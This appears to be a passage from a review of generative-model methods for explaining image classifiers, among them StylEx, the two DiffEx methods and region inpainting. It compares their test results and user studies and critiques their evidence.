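The number of photographs also limits the precision. Forty photographs with 64 variants each give 2,560 variants, but only 40 independent cases. If the dark muzzle is more common among the kept variants in 30 of the 40 photographs, this is strong evidence for the class as a whole, while 22 of 40 could easily happen by chance. Photographs whose box leaves out the muzzle can't count as evidence for or against this.

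Rombach and colleagues offer an example of a claim about the whole classifier. They sampled images from the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50. The samples showed recognisable members of the right class when the input was a patch of pure texture, but became unrecognisable when the input was a photograph stylised to remove its texture. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images recognised the shapes instead. This fits an earlier hypothesis that such networks rely mainly on texture, but the evidence is a set of example images, not a count over many classes.

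### Building class-level accounts with a generator

Some methods start with many images and look for properties that change the classifier's output across all of them. *Explaining in Style* (2021), by Google researchers, introduced an influential method of this kind, StylEx. It trains a GAN whose generator has a style code, a list of numbers, each of which often controls one visible property, such as the size of the pupils. The generator also receives the classifier's output for the original image, and training penalises it if the classifier responds differently to the rebuilt image. This pushes the generator to reproduce the details that matter to the classifier.

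A search called AttFind then selects the important numbers in the style code:

1. Take a set of images that the classifier does not assign to the target class.
2. Shift each number up and down in turn, and record how the target class's score changes.
3. Select the number and direction with the largest average increase.
4. Set aside the images in which this shift alone had a large effect, and repeat with the rest.

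To test the selection, the researchers changed up to ten of these attributes in each of 1,000 images and counted how often the classifier changed its decision. They also tried a generator trained without the classifier:

| Classifier | Decisions changed, generator trained with the classifier | Decisions changed, generator trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% |
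| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| Wild cat species | 66.7% | 18.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% |
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0.0% |

Training the generator with the classifier made little difference for faces but was essential for retinas, because a generator trained without the classifier drew only healthy ones. An inpainter trained on general photographs could also fail to draw signs of disease when it refills a region of a medical image, and the user might then wrongly conclude that those signs don't affect the classifier's decision. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that it took 40 attributes to change 94% of the classifier's decisions.

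*Explaining in Style* also shows why a class-level account can't replace an explanation of one decision. When the classifier judged one person's age, the five most influential attributes were not the ones with the largest average effect over many faces.

Two separate methods share the name DiffEx. The one in *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) gives a few images to a vision-language model, which produces a hierarchy of attributes in words, such as "facial hair", then "beard", then "goatee". A diffusion model adds each attribute to a set of photographs, and the method averages the classifier's scores for the edited images. A beam search keeps the best few broad attributes and tries their subtypes, keeping a subtype only if it raises the score further. This saves time, but the search will miss an important subtype if its parent attribute scores poorly.

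The method showed that a collar made a classifier of cats and dogs more likely to predict "dog", perhaps because dogs wear collars more often in the training images. It also showed that grey hair and glasses together raised a person's apparent age more than either did alone.

Kazimi and colleagues argue that their method covers more attributes than StylEx, but their comparison counts only the attributes that *Explaining in Style* mentions, so it doesn't show what StylEx could have found. They acknowledge that their list may leave out relevant features, particularly in specialised fields, and that an edit may change more than the intended attribute.

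In *DiffEx*, Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues (2025) don't need a list. As in StylEx, they train a generator together with the classifier, but their generator is a diffusion model. They then learn a set of directions in its latent space, training each direction to have a similar effect across images and a different effect from the other directions. Finally, they rank the directions by the average change in the classifier's score.

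Bourou and colleagues tested this on faces and on microscope images of cells with and without a drug. The cell images are a useful test because biologists already know what the drugs do. Nocodazole scatters the Golgi apparatus, a structure inside the cell, and changing images along the highest-ranked direction from untreated to treated cells scattered it too. They also measured the Golgi area in real images. In the text they report a larger area for untreated cells, but in a figure caption they report a larger area for treated cells, which fits the scattering better.

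On these images, all the directions had the same effect, so the method didn't separate several attributes. On faces, some of the ten directions visibly changed the picture but barely changed the classifier's output. Bourou and colleagues rank these low because they want to explain changes of class. The low-ranked directions are more useful for finding invariances, since they show what the classifier ignores across many faces.

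*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that chooses its own experiments to test which attributes a classifier relies on. The agent can generate images from text prompts, edit existing images and compare the classifier's scores.

### Refilling a region or editing attributes

The main advantage of the region-based method is that it starts from a decision the classifier actually made, whereas an attribute with a large average effect may have played no part in that decision. The variants keep the surroundings of the original photograph, and the saliency map is the reason for changing this region rather than another.

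The method also needs no list of concepts. A vision-language model is unlikely to output "a dark smudge below the nose" as a concept, but a generator can draw one and a user can notice it. The user also doesn't have to train a generator for each classifier, which StylEx and the method of Bourou and colleagues require.

The main disadvantage of refilling the salient region is that it changes many features at once. StylEx can widen the pupils and leave most other features unchanged, so the cause of a change in score is clearer.

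A box also can't capture properties that spread over the whole image. *Explaining in Style* makes a similar objection to heatmaps, which can't represent attributes such as size or colour well. If a classifier of buildings relies on the colour of the light, no single region contains the evidence. If a dog classifier relies on a collar but the saliency map marks only the dog's face, every refill leaves the collar in place.

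Refills don't require a list of concepts at the start, but to make a claim about the class, someone has to name the features and count them across photographs. It therefore makes sense to use refills to discover candidate features, then test each one with single-attribute edits on a new set of photographs.

### What people make of generated images

User studies have mostly tested whether people can identify the change in an edited image. In *Explaining in Style*, participants saw two animations of one attribute, then picked which of two others showed the same attribute. They were right 92% to 98% of the time with StylEx and 65% to 91% of the time with an older way of selecting attributes. Guessing would give 50%.

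The 91% was for leaves, where the older method's ten best attributes changed only 14.6% of the classifier's decisions. People can evidently recognise an attribute easily even when it has little effect on the classifier, so this kind of test doesn't show that an explanation is correct.

In a second part, other participants described the changing attribute in one to four words. Everyone used "glasses" for the most important attribute of the age classifier. For all but one of the StylEx attributes, the descriptions shared at least one word. This is encouraging for counting features across photographs, which only works if people name them consistently.

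Kazimi and colleagues asked 50 people to rate the edits from 1 to 5. The average rating for whether an edit changed only the intended attribute was 3.2 for both birds and faces, barely above the middle of the scale. This suggests that many edits had visible side effects, which may also have affected the classifier, although the paper presents the result as a success.

In their other study, 35 people saw edited photographs of birds and chose the edited attribute from four options. They were right 88.4% of the time with DiffEx, 76.5% with StylEx and 53% with Grad-CAM. But the DiffEx images came with the name of the attribute, while the StylEx images had no label. Some of DiffEx's lead over StylEx may therefore come from participants reading the answer, so the study can't show that DiffEx's images explain more.

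Tausani and colleagues showed 25 people images that Stretch-and-Squeeze had generated, which were meant to preserve a class's score, and asked them to choose among 12 categories. People recognised images made for an adversarially trained ResNet50 more often than those made for a standard one. As the search measured distance at deeper layers, recognition got worse for the adversarially trained network but improved for the standard one. A class score can evidently stay high for images that people can't identify, so meaningless-looking content isn't enough reason to discard a kept variant.

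That test measured recognition, and none of these studies examined whether kept variants help people predict a classifier's decisions. The user study of structured attention graphs has a suitable design. One group would see a photograph with a set of kept and rejected variants, another would see only the saliency map, and both would predict which of two new variants keeps the class. A third group that saw only the kept variants would show whether people need the rejected ones too.
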